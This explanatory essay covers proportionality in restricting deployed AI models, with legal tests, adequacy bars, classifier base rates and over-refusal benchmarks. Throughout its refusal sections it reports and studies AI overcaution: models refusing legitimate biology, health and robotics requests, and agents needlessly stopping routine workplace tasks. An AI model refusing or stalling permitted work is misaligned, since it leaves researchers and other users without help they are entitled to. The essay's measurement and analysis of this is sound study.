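# Proportionality in interventions on deployed AI systems

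## What makes an intervention proportionate

When an AI model already in public use is found to help with a dangerous task, such as making a virus more infectious, the company that runs it can block such requests or switch the model off. Blocking keeps the model available for everything else, but it also stops some legitimate requests from professional virus researchers. Switching the model off ends its misuse along with every other use. Both are interventions, meaning steps that change what a deployed AI system may do, for whom, or whether it runs at all. Proportionality is a principle for choosing between them. Roughly, whoever intervenes should do enough to address the harm while restricting legitimate users no more than that requires. The idea comes from law, where courts apply it to governments that restrict people's rights or livelihoods.

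Anthropic, a US developer, faced a similar choice before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its tests indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon real help that they could not find elsewhere. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company could hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined its safeguards, or release it at once with almost all biology questions blocked. It chose the block, knowing that this would frustrate many people with harmless questions, who would get answers from a less capable model instead. In August it retrained the safeguard, and the number of biology questions diverted to the less capable model fell by about 85% in its tests. Judging whether the original block was proportionate requires knowing what else Anthropic could have done and how much protection was enough.

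### Where an operator can act

An operator has more choices than blocking and switching off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents and drew up a catalogue of steps that a developer can take after release. It runs from banning single users, through limits on how often people may use a model and what they may use it for, to destroying the model. Adding the methods that work inside a model gives seven points of intervention, here in rough order from narrow to blunt:

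1. The user. The operator bans an account, caps the number of prompts it may send in an hour, or reserves a capability for people it has vetted.
2. The request or the answer. A classifier, a smaller automated system that judges whether a text is harmful, reads what goes into the model or what comes out, and the operator refuses or reroutes whatever it flags.
3. The agent's action. An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, so that it can run code or send an email as well as write text. An action filter checks each step the agent proposes before the step happens.
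4. The model's internal activity. Activations are the temporary numbers that a model computes while it works on a particular input. By changing them as the model runs (activation steering), an operator can push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
5. The weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns any input into an output. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from them.
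6. A feature. The operator takes away web browsing, say, or customers' ability to train the model further on their own data.
7. The whole model. The operator withdraws it from the market.

A narrow intervention targets a specific kind of request, action, knowledge or user, while a blunt one removes a whole feature, capability or model for everyone. The order of the list is a little arbitrary in the middle, because an operator can steer activations in only some conversations, whereas new weights affect everyone who uses that copy of the model.

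Operators can also combine these steps. In a hypothetical scenario that O'Brien and colleagues use to illustrate their catalogue, a company discovers that agents built on its model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company caps prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts the cap months later, after identifying the culprits. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it no longer controls access and can't enforce most of these restrictions.

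### The test that courts use

The Court of Justice of the European Union stated the European version of the legal test in *Fedesa and Others* (1990, case C-331/88). The European Community had banned five hormones used in livestock, and an industry federation and several companies argued that the ban went too far. The court held that a ban on an economic activity is lawful only if it is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective. If several measures are appropriate, the authority must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

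Four years earlier, the Supreme Court of Canada had set out a very similar test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Canadian law presumed that anyone caught with an illegal drug meant to traffic in it, and left the accused to prove otherwise. The court said that a limit on a right must serve an objective important enough to override the right. The limit must also be rationally connected to that objective, impair the right "as little as possible", and have effects proportionate to the objective. The court struck down the presumption because it failed this test.

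For an AI system, the requirement of a legitimate aim means identifying the specific harm the step should reduce. The Department of Justice Canada notes in its guide *Section 1* that courts distrust abstract objectives and do not accept a mere description of the chosen means as an objective. "Blocking biology questions" would fail because it describes the means. A better aim would be "keeping people from getting help with biological weapons that they could not get elsewhere", because one can ask how far any given step reduces that harm.

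The next step is suitability, which asks whether the intervention would actually reduce the harm. Canadian courts make this easy to satisfy, since a government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may help. An AI intervention can still fail, for instance when another public model gives the same help to anybody who asks. *R. v. Oakes* was decided at this step. Possessing a very small quantity of a drug is poor evidence of an intention to sell it, so the court called the presumption of that intention "overinclusive" and never reached the remaining steps. Later Canadian cases deal with overbreadth at the next step, minimal impairment. A classifier that treated every question about a pathogen as evidence of a weapons project would rely on the same kind of bad inference as the presumption in *Oakes*.

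In the necessity step, the operator checks whether another option would also reduce the harm enough while burdening legitimate users less. Most of the effort in choosing an intervention goes into this comparison. The next part of this section discusses what counts as "enough".

Last, the operator has to ask whether preventing the harm justifies the use that the intervention destroys. Even the least disruptive adequate measure can do more harm than it prevents, and the operator should then accept the original harm or look for a better tool. Canadian judges have rarely decided a case on this step alone. The Department of Justice Canada counts one case, *R. v. K.R.J.*, in which a measure passed every other step and failed this one.

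The two courts ask much the same questions but differ on who has to answer them. In Canada the party that wants the limit must justify it with "cogent and persuasive" evidence, and the judges will want to know which alternatives were available. An operator held to that standard would record the narrower options it considered and why each was inadequate. In *Fedesa* the judges deferred to the legislature, and would have overturned the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". The companies claimed to have scientific evidence that the hormones were safe, but the court declined to investigate because national authorities disagreed about the danger and the legislature was entitled to settle the matter. Evidence about AI misuse is usually thin, so the choice between these two approaches will often decide a case before anyone compares options.

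None of this law binds an AI company that reconfigures its own product. The Canadian test protects constitutional rights against the state, and a user who gets a worse answer about viruses has normally lost a useful tool but no right. Only the order of the questions carries over to interventions on AI systems.

### The adequacy bar

On its own, the rule "choose the least disruptive response" always leads to doing nothing, because no intervention disrupts legitimate use less than that. The rule also needs an adequacy bar, which is the minimum share of the harm that a response must remove to be sufficient. Suppose each option *i* removes a share *R<sub>i</sub>* of the harm and causes collateral disruption *C<sub>i</sub>* (the legitimate use that it blocks, degrades or delays). The operator should discard every option with *R<sub>i</sub>* below the bar *b* and choose the remaining option with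 the smallest *C<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cap on prompts would remove 40% of some harm, a classifier 90%, and withdrawal of the model 100%, and that the unwanted side effects increase in the same order. If the operator must remove at least 30% of the harm, it should impose the cap. If the minimum is 80%, it should install the classifier, and at 95% it has to withdraw the model. Two people can agree on every fact about these options and still disagree about which one is proportionate because they have different minimums in mind, so it helps to state those minimums early in the argument.

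Requiring an alternative to be as effective as shutdown is as unhelpful as requiring no effectiveness at all. Nothing prevents misuse of a model as thoroughly as switching it off, so the first requirement would make shutdown the answer every time. Canadian law has faced the same problem. According to the Department of Justice Canada, a government need not accept a less effective option than the one it chose, which taken literally would justify almost any drastic measure. But the courts do not require an alternative to achieve the objective to exactly the same degree, only "in a real and substantial manner". That standard is vague, and probably has to be, but it rules out both extremes.

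Sometimes only a blunt measure will achieve the aim. The challengers in *Fedesa* argued that informing consumers would be enough, without a ban on hormones. The court accepted that information and labelling could not remove the barriers to trade between countries with different rules, given the need to protect health. Permitting only the "natural" hormones would not obviously have prevented a black market either, and partial permission would have required expensive controls with no guarantee of success. This reasoning depended heavily on the stated aim. If the legislature had wanted only to reassure anxious shoppers, labels might well have been adequate.

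Exemptions for trusted people raise a similar difficulty. In a 2009 case, members of a Hutterite colony in Alberta objected on religious grounds to being photographed for driving licences. The Chief Justice found evidence that a universal photo system would prevent identity theft better than one with exemptions, according to *Church Law Bulletin No. 27* from the Canadian law firm Carters. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary AI company facing a similar choice. Its filters are failing against a wave of attacks, and it considers keeping the model running for approved customers only. It concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone. On those facts, withdrawal was the least disruptive adequate response.

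More severe harms presumably justify interventions that disrupt more legitimate use. Anthropic justified its very broad biology block on the ground that misuse in that field could be catastrophic, and few people would accept as many mistaken blocks to keep a model from writing spam. Operators should arguably also decide how much disruption is acceptable before an incident, because afterwards they can set the limit to fit the intervention they already prefer. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend that developers prepare thresholds for action in advance.

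### Counting what legitimate users lose

Safeguards that sort requests make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request or action that the safeguard treats as harmful. A false negative is a harmful one that it misses. The counts below are invented, for a classifier that reads 10,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
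| Harmless requests | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier misses, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Neither rate is the share of flags that are wrong, which in this table is 198 out of 288, or more than two thirds. The 85% fall in Fable 5's diverted biology questions is a change in the total number of flags, both right and wrong, so it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses.

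A safeguard with a low false-positive rate can still disrupt many legitimate uses if enough harmless requests pass through it. Suppose a service receives five million harmless questions about health and biology a day. A filter that wrongly stops 2% of them blocks 100,000. If the same service has an obscure feature with 20,000 legitimate uses a day, removing the feature altogether blocks a fifth as many. A precise filter on a common subject can therefore be more disruptive than removing a rarely used feature. The size of each person's loss also matters, because someone who built a business on the obscure feature may lose far more than someone whose question goes to a slightly weaker model.

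Averages over all users are a poor guide to that second kind of loss. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement at the launch of Fable 5 that more than 95% of sessions involved no diversion to the weaker model. Because almost all biology questions were blocked, a biologist could have been diverted in nearly every session without changing that average much. Some of the people affected go elsewhere. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Anthropic's models, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, the operator loses both customers and some of its protection.

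Published error rates can also leave out much of the collateral harm. Anthropic sets its biology classifier to block a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless, and it counts those blocks as false positives. It does not count blocks on dual-use work, such as virology or toxicology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. A vaccine researcher who asks Fable 5 about this and gets the weaker model loses as much as if the classifier had made a mistake, but the block is not counted as a false positive because the classifier worked as Anthropic intended.

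Even a very precise safeguard can have drawbacks that error rates don't measure. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard against using the model to develop other advanced language models. Anthropic explained on its developer account, quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog, that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Users objected to restrictions they could not see. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, accepting some loss of precision for the sake of openness. It told Fortune (2026) that people might see more false positives as a result.

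A measure can also affect more people than it targets. In June 2026 a US government order barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5, but to comply Anthropic had to disable the model for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Yet a broad measure sometimes does little harm. O'Brien and colleagues point to Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Meta's science model Galactica, which the companies withdrew after 16 hours and three days respectively, before many people depended on them. Withdrawing a model built into thousands of other companies' products would break those products, and in some industries it could lead to deaths.

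## Measuring refusals of legitimate requests

Over-refusal, a model's refusal of requests it should have answered, is a collateral harm that an operator can estimate before release. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model that refuses because of the word "kill" protects no one. To measure how often this happens, researchers have built test sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

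### How a test set works

An over-refusal test needs harmless prompts that look harmful, because models already answer nearly all plainly innocent ones. Most researchers also include harmful prompts, because otherwise a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score. A judge then labels each response as a refusal or not. Some judges are programs that search for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", and others are language models that read the whole response.

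Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, the first test set made for this purpose, in 2023. They wrote the prompts by hand, playing on figures of speech and words with two meanings. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains that only the safe ones count towards the over-refusal rate.

Justin Cui and colleagues automated the process in *OR-Bench* (2024). They produced 80,000 prompts by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still resembled the originals, then using other models to filter out any that remained harmful. According to *SCANS* (2024), the collection also has a harder subset of about 1,000 and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

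Both test sets are now too easy for leading models. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models answered nearly everything in the classic over-refusal collections, which Jordan described as "close to saturated". Anthropic reports that its Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Old tests may also rank models badly. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared several of them with freshly generated prompts. The fresh prompts ranked models in roughly the same order as OR-Bench, but their agreement with XSTest was slightly worse than chance.

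### Results in biology and health

Models still refuse many requests on specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts about protein design, grouped in 47 bundles of three. The prompts in each bundle set the same task for different proteins. One bundle asks for a new protein that will bind tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates as a potential weapon in the dual-use version. Because the task is the same, any difference in refusals within a bundle should come from the target. *RefusalBench* also includes 15 separate prompts with an openly harmful aim, which any well-aligned model should refuse.

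In May 2026 they gave each of 19 models every prompt five times. A panel of judge models sorted the answers into five classes, from full compliance to no response. The strict refusal rate is the share of answers that decline the task or deflect to a different one. On the 141 main prompts, this rate ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table gives refusal rates for seven of the models.

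| Model | Benign | Dual-use | All 141 prompts | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

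Over-refusal is clearest in the benign prompts, which concern ordinary human proteins. Anthropic's four models together refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, apparently using a few stock templates, so these figures probably describe the whole service, including any classifiers around the model.

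SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports fewer refusals of legitimate requests. Almost every model answered nearly all of its benign biology questions, and the lowest scorer answered 75%. Most of the mistaken refusals were of questions closely related to dangerous knowledge. The two results are compatible if models answer general questions about biology but often refuse hands-on design work, which is all that RefusalBench covers. A protein engineer may meet refusals every day even though someone revising for a biology exam will rarely meet one.

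Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger health test, *Health-ORSC-Bench*, with a method like OR-Bench's. They collected 2,306 harmful health prompts and had a model rewrite them into 39,886 prompts that were meant to be harmless. Seven moderation models then voted on each rewritten prompt, and the team kept the 31,920 that at least four passed. They tested 30 models on the benchmark. On the hardest prompts, about 1,000 in all, OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

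The hard subset contains only prompts that at least ten of the same 30 models had refused, so the average refusal rate on it had to be at least a third. The subset is useful for comparing models with each other, but it doesn't measure how often they refuse health questions in general. Some of the labels are also doubtful. One prompt labelled harmless asks for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". The wording is unclear, but it seems to be a request to make images of skin support a false diagnosis, so the 15 models that refused it had some reason to do so.

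The measured refusal rate also depends on how answers are judged. Zhang and colleagues first counted refusals by searching for keywords and found that Qwen-Max refused almost nothing. When they had another model grade the content of its answers to the hard prompts, only about 70% answered even partially. Language models can also be bad judges. In a follow-up test by Weidener and colleagues, one judge labeled 58.1% of the answers it graded "non-responses". The team looked at those answers, found long technical text, and stopped counting that label as a refusal.

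### Why a refusal rate alone misleads

Ranked by overall refusal rate, Kimi K2.6 looks like the safest model in the table. But it refuses harmless requests almost as often as dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's *J*, a statistic that measures how well a test separates two groups:

*J* = (share of harmful prompts refused) − (share of harmless prompts refused)

In terms of error rates, *J* equals 1 minus the false-negative rate minus the false-positive rate. A model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones scores 1. One that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. Taking the dual-use prompts as the harmful group and the benign prompts as the harmless group:

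- Kimi K2.6: 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038
- Grok 4.20: 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787

Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has the highest *J* of all 19 models, although it ranks only seventh by refusal rate.

By the same calculation, Claude Opus got worse between versions 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both refused about a third of the benign prompts and all the dual-use ones. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign prompts and had no room to improve on the dual-use ones, so *J* fell from 0.67 to 0.23. The new version gained no protection on this test, though it might have gained some against attacks that the test didn't include. The later Opus 4.8 recovered some of the loss, refusing 57% of the benign prompts according to Applied Scientific Intelligence's online leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, which used a partly different panel of judges for that model.

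*J* depends heavily on which prompts count as harmful. The leaderboard uses the 15 openly harmful prompts instead of the dual-use ones, which raises Grok's *J* to 0.97 and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.13 to 0.92. Gemini's rises because it helps with most dual-use requests but refuses nearly all the openly harmful ones. Neither choice is clearly right. The dual-use prompts are set in legitimate research (a protein that binds to a toxin might be an antidote), so it is odd to score every refusal of them as a success, but the 15 openly harmful prompts are a small and easy test.

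*J* also weighs both kinds of error equally, which an operator guarding against a catastrophe would not want. An adequacy bar handles this better. If an operator needs a model to refuse at least 95% of dual-use requests, Grok fails despite its excellent *J*. Of the models in the table that pass, Opus 4.5 refuses the fewest benign prompts. If the operator only needs 95% of openly harmful requests refused, Grok passes and is the least disruptive choice. *J* is a good way to spot a model that can't tell the two groups apart, but the operator still has to decide how much protection is enough.

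Refusal rates and *J* do not account for partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such answers, with caveats or omissions, on 64.3% of dual-use prompts. These may have been sensible compromises or may have disclosed harmful information, depending on their content, which Weidener and colleagues have not yet analysed.

Studies disagree about whether models have to refuse more harmless requests in order to block more harmful ones. *SSP-Bench* found that models that refuse more of one kind also tend to refuse more of the other, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean that both measures put the models in exactly the same order). *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found essentially no relationship. It audited 21 models with publicly available weights on four benchmarks, including XSTest and OR-Bench, and used two language models to judge more than seven million answers.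 The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer) was −0.03. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and gave unsafe answers to 29.7%. Those two models fit the idea of a trade-off, but Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures, and Airavata, a model for Hindi, refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones.

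The studies probably disagree partly because they counted different things. *SSP-Bench* correlated refusal rates with each other. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harm only when the answer was unsafe, so a model could do well by replying harmlessly to a harmful prompt. Their two judges also agreed much less about unsafe answers than about refusals, which makes the harm figures less reliable. Still, the example of Qwen-2.5-7B suggests that a model can be safe without frequent over-refusal, at least on tests of this difficulty.

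### Why safety training causes over-refusal

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, but most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Training can teach the model to associate refusal with the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" in the request, as well as with the fraud. They call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

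To test this idea, they took the harmful requests from a training set and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harmful intent while changing as little else as possible. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to get documents out of it "legally and securely". They then gave safety training to a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused requests. Before the training, it refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary instructions carried most of the weight in training, it refused 71.4%, and this fell to 45.4% for versions reworded to be much less like the originals. So the closer a harmless request is to something in the harmful training data, the more likely the model is to refuse it, as their explanation predicts.

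They propose training the model to answer the cleaned-up requests. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general-purpose instructions, the usual way to keep a model helpful. With the general instructions, the safety-trained Llama refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, which shows how crude this kind of training can be. With the 248 examples, it refused 1%. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the 248 examples cut refusals from nearly 100% to 59%, still far above the 17% before safety training. They also made the model answer more harmful requests, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harm involved. In one test, the share it answered rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 86% before safety training.

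Lu and colleagues at Huawei studied how refusals spread between prompts during training. Training adjusts a model's weights a little for each example, and the gradient gives the direction of the adjustment. When a model is trained to refuse a harmful prompt *x*, its probability of refusing another prompt *x′* changes roughly in proportion to *K*(*x′*, *x*), which measures how similar the two prompts' gradients are. If a harmless prompt has nearly the same gradient as a harmful one, training the model to refuse the harmful prompt also teaches it to refuse the harmless one.

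In small samples of prompts, they found that *K* was high between toxic prompts and harmless lookalikes throughout training. Consistent with this, after training on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, their two larger models refused more than 90% of toxic prompts and more than 20% of the lookalikes. Midway through training, a smaller model had about a 10% probability of refusing a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

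Their remedy is an extra stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of toxic prompts and harmless lookalikes. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety or general ability. However, the 250 lookalikes used in this stage are the safe prompts from XSTest, which is also one of their five tests of over-refusal. A good XSTest score is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles new prompts, and the other four tests are more informative.

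Adding correct answers to harmless lookalikes doesn't always solve the problem, and Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. In Llama-2-7B-Chat the gradients from harmful examples all point in a few shared directions, so they add up. For a lookalike prompt *x*, define the model's preference for refusing as

*m* = log *p*(refusal | *x*) − log *p*(helpful answer | *x*)

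The combined gradient of the harmful examples aligns more closely with the gradient for refusing *x* than with the gradient for answering it, so it tends to increase *m* even though the training data contains the right answer. Chen and colleagues subtract from each lookalike's gradient *g* the part *Pg* that lies in the shared refusal directions. They don't change the gradients of the harmful examples, because weakening those might make the model less safe. Together with a step that separates the two groups' representations, this reduced over-refusal by up to 14% more, in relative terms, than the next-best method and slightly improved safety.

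In all three accounts, a model refuses harmless requests because its internal representations of them resemble those of harmful ones, and the accounts are consistent with each other. The evidence comes mostly from models of eight billion weights or fewer, which are much smaller than typical commercial systems. Operators who don't want to retrain a model can also steer its activations as it runs, as *SCANS* does.

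### Who bears the cost

Biologists have the best-documented complaints. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware describes his experience with leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration". LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it has an interest in the subject, but the RefusalBench figures for protein design support Boyle's account. Automation makes the problem worse, because a refusal at any step can halt the whole workflow. If a model had an independent 10% chance of refusing each step, a ten-step workflow would finish only about 35% of the time.

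Refusal rates for legitimate medical requests vary by subject and model. GPT-5 refused 77% of Zhang and colleagues' hard prompts about self-harm, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 37%. On the hard prompts about biological and chemical harm, each refused 83%, while Gemini 3 Pro refused only 21%. A toxicologist and a psychiatrist might therefore disagree about which model is overcautious. The prompts were all in English, so the results may not hold in other languages.

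Models that control robots can also over-refuse. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on matched harmful and benign instructions for a robot that attends to patients. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the benign instructions, and 44 refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, more than earlier Claude models. A nurse could work around an occasional refusal, but probably wouldn't keep using a robot that refused a third of reasonable instructions.

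People who defend computer systems ask many of the questions that attackers ask. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Fable 5 came out, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its cybersecurity and biology questions. Defenders usually still got an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8.

Other refusals affect people because of who they are. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. The related Llama-3-8B refused a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. In *SSP-Bench*, harmless questions about hate and discrimination also drew the most refusals, 16.3% on average, compared with 3.3% for questions about illegal activities. A safeguard against bigotry can therefore block harmless requests from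 the people it is meant to protect. The same audit found models weaker at resisting attacks on disabled people, so the groups whose harmless requests are refused are not always the ones that benefit from the safeguard.

### Why live traffic gives different figures

Test designers choose prompts that are likely to provoke refusals, unlike most real requests. The over-refusal rate in live traffic is an average over every kind of harmless request, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose 1% of harmless requests look dangerous, and the model refuses half of those and 0.1% of the rest. It then refuses about 0.6% of all harmless requests, but it would refuse 50% of the prompts in a test made up entirely of harmless requests that look dangerous. Both figures are correct, and an operator needs to know the traffic mix to convert one into the other.

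Results also depend on the system prompt, the instructions that a business adds before a user's message, which many tests leave out. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternatives on 36 of their test prompts, including no system prompt and one that told the model to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. Those of the three models from other companies varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mainly because of the instruction to refuse when in doubt. A business that adds a cautious system prompt may therefore see a much higher refusal rate than the one published for the same model.

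Even with perfect data from live traffic, the rate of wrongful refusals depends on whether the denominator is requests, sessions or users. Suppose that 1,000 users, 40 of them biologists, each hold ten sessions of ten harmless requests, and the model wrongly refuses 400 of these 100,000 requests. In one case, it refuses each biologist once in every session and never refuses anyone else. In another, it refuses 400 different users once each, regardless of profession.

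| Measure | Refusals fall on biologists | Refusals spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests refused | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of sessions with a refusal | 4% | 4% |
| Share of users with a refusal | 4% | 40% |
| Share of biologists' sessions with a refusal | 100% | about 4% |

The first two figures are the same in both cases, so they don't show how much more the biologists lose in one of them. The share of users affected is also misleading by itself, because it makes evenly spread refusals look ten times worse even though each affected user lost only one answer in a hundred.

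Reports about Fable 5 differ in this way without contradicting each other. Anthropic's launch figure was fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw a switch to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Vals AI's figure of nearly 100% was for two subjects. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, found a switch on the first turn of "essentially every session" on his account, including one in which he had typed only a greeting.

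For AI agents, the natural way to measure wrongful refusals is per decision. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether agents in workplace scenarios know when to proceed and when to hold back. The agents wrongly held back in 28.1% of the cases where proceeding was right, and wrongly proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have stopped. Proceeding was right in about 53% of the scenarios, so wrong stops made up roughly 15% of all decisions. If the 28.1% rate held in an office where nearly every task is routine, more than a quarter of all decisions would be needless stops.

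## Setting the threshold when harm is rare

Even when 1% of requests are harmful, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong. For the most serious kinds of misuse, the share in live traffic is probably far below 1%, which tends to make an even larger proportion of flags wrong. Most classifiers give each request a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to block. To choose well, the operator has to estimate how many flags will be wrong and decide how many wrong flags are worth accepting to stop one harmful request.

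### Why most flags are wrong

Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged request really is harmful:

*P*(harmful | flagged) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of which are harmful (1 in 100,000), and its classifier catches 95 of the harmful ones.

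| False-positive rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 95 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

The first two rates come from Anthropic's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that a new version flagged 0.05% of live traffic. Both figures are shares of all traffic, but they are close to false-positive rates as long as harm is rare. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the later paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

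Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would hardly change the table. In the first row, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 0.25% to 0.26%. The false-positive rate matters far more because it applies to nearly ten million requests, while the catch rate applies to a hundred.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that when break-ins are rare, most alarms will be false unless the detector's false-alarm rate is very low. It considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his target of 1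 in 100,000.

Rates this low are also hard to measure. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. The service flagged none of the roughly 115 harmless English messages in the romance-scam test, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of messages were scams, as many as four in five flags could be wrong. As a rule of thumb, an operator needs about 6,000 harmless requests without a flag to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%.

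Those requests also have to resemble the operator's own traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of one public collection of ordinary chats. With the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another collection.

### When to block a request that is probably harmless

A classifier whose flags are nearly all wrong can still be worth using. Let *q* be the probability that a particular request is harmful, *C<sub>block</sub>* the cost of blocking a harmless request, and *C<sub>miss</sub>* the cost of answering a harmful one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C<sub>block</sub>*, and answering has an expected cost of *qC<sub>miss</sub>*. Blocking is cheaper when

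*q* > *C<sub>block</sub>* / (*C<sub>block</sub>* + *C<sub>miss</sub>*)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general form of this rule and applied it to credit cards. A bank can rationally refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate, because it loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment but only annoys a customer if it refuses a legitimate one. With his illustrative costs, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $100 payment only once it passes about 15%.

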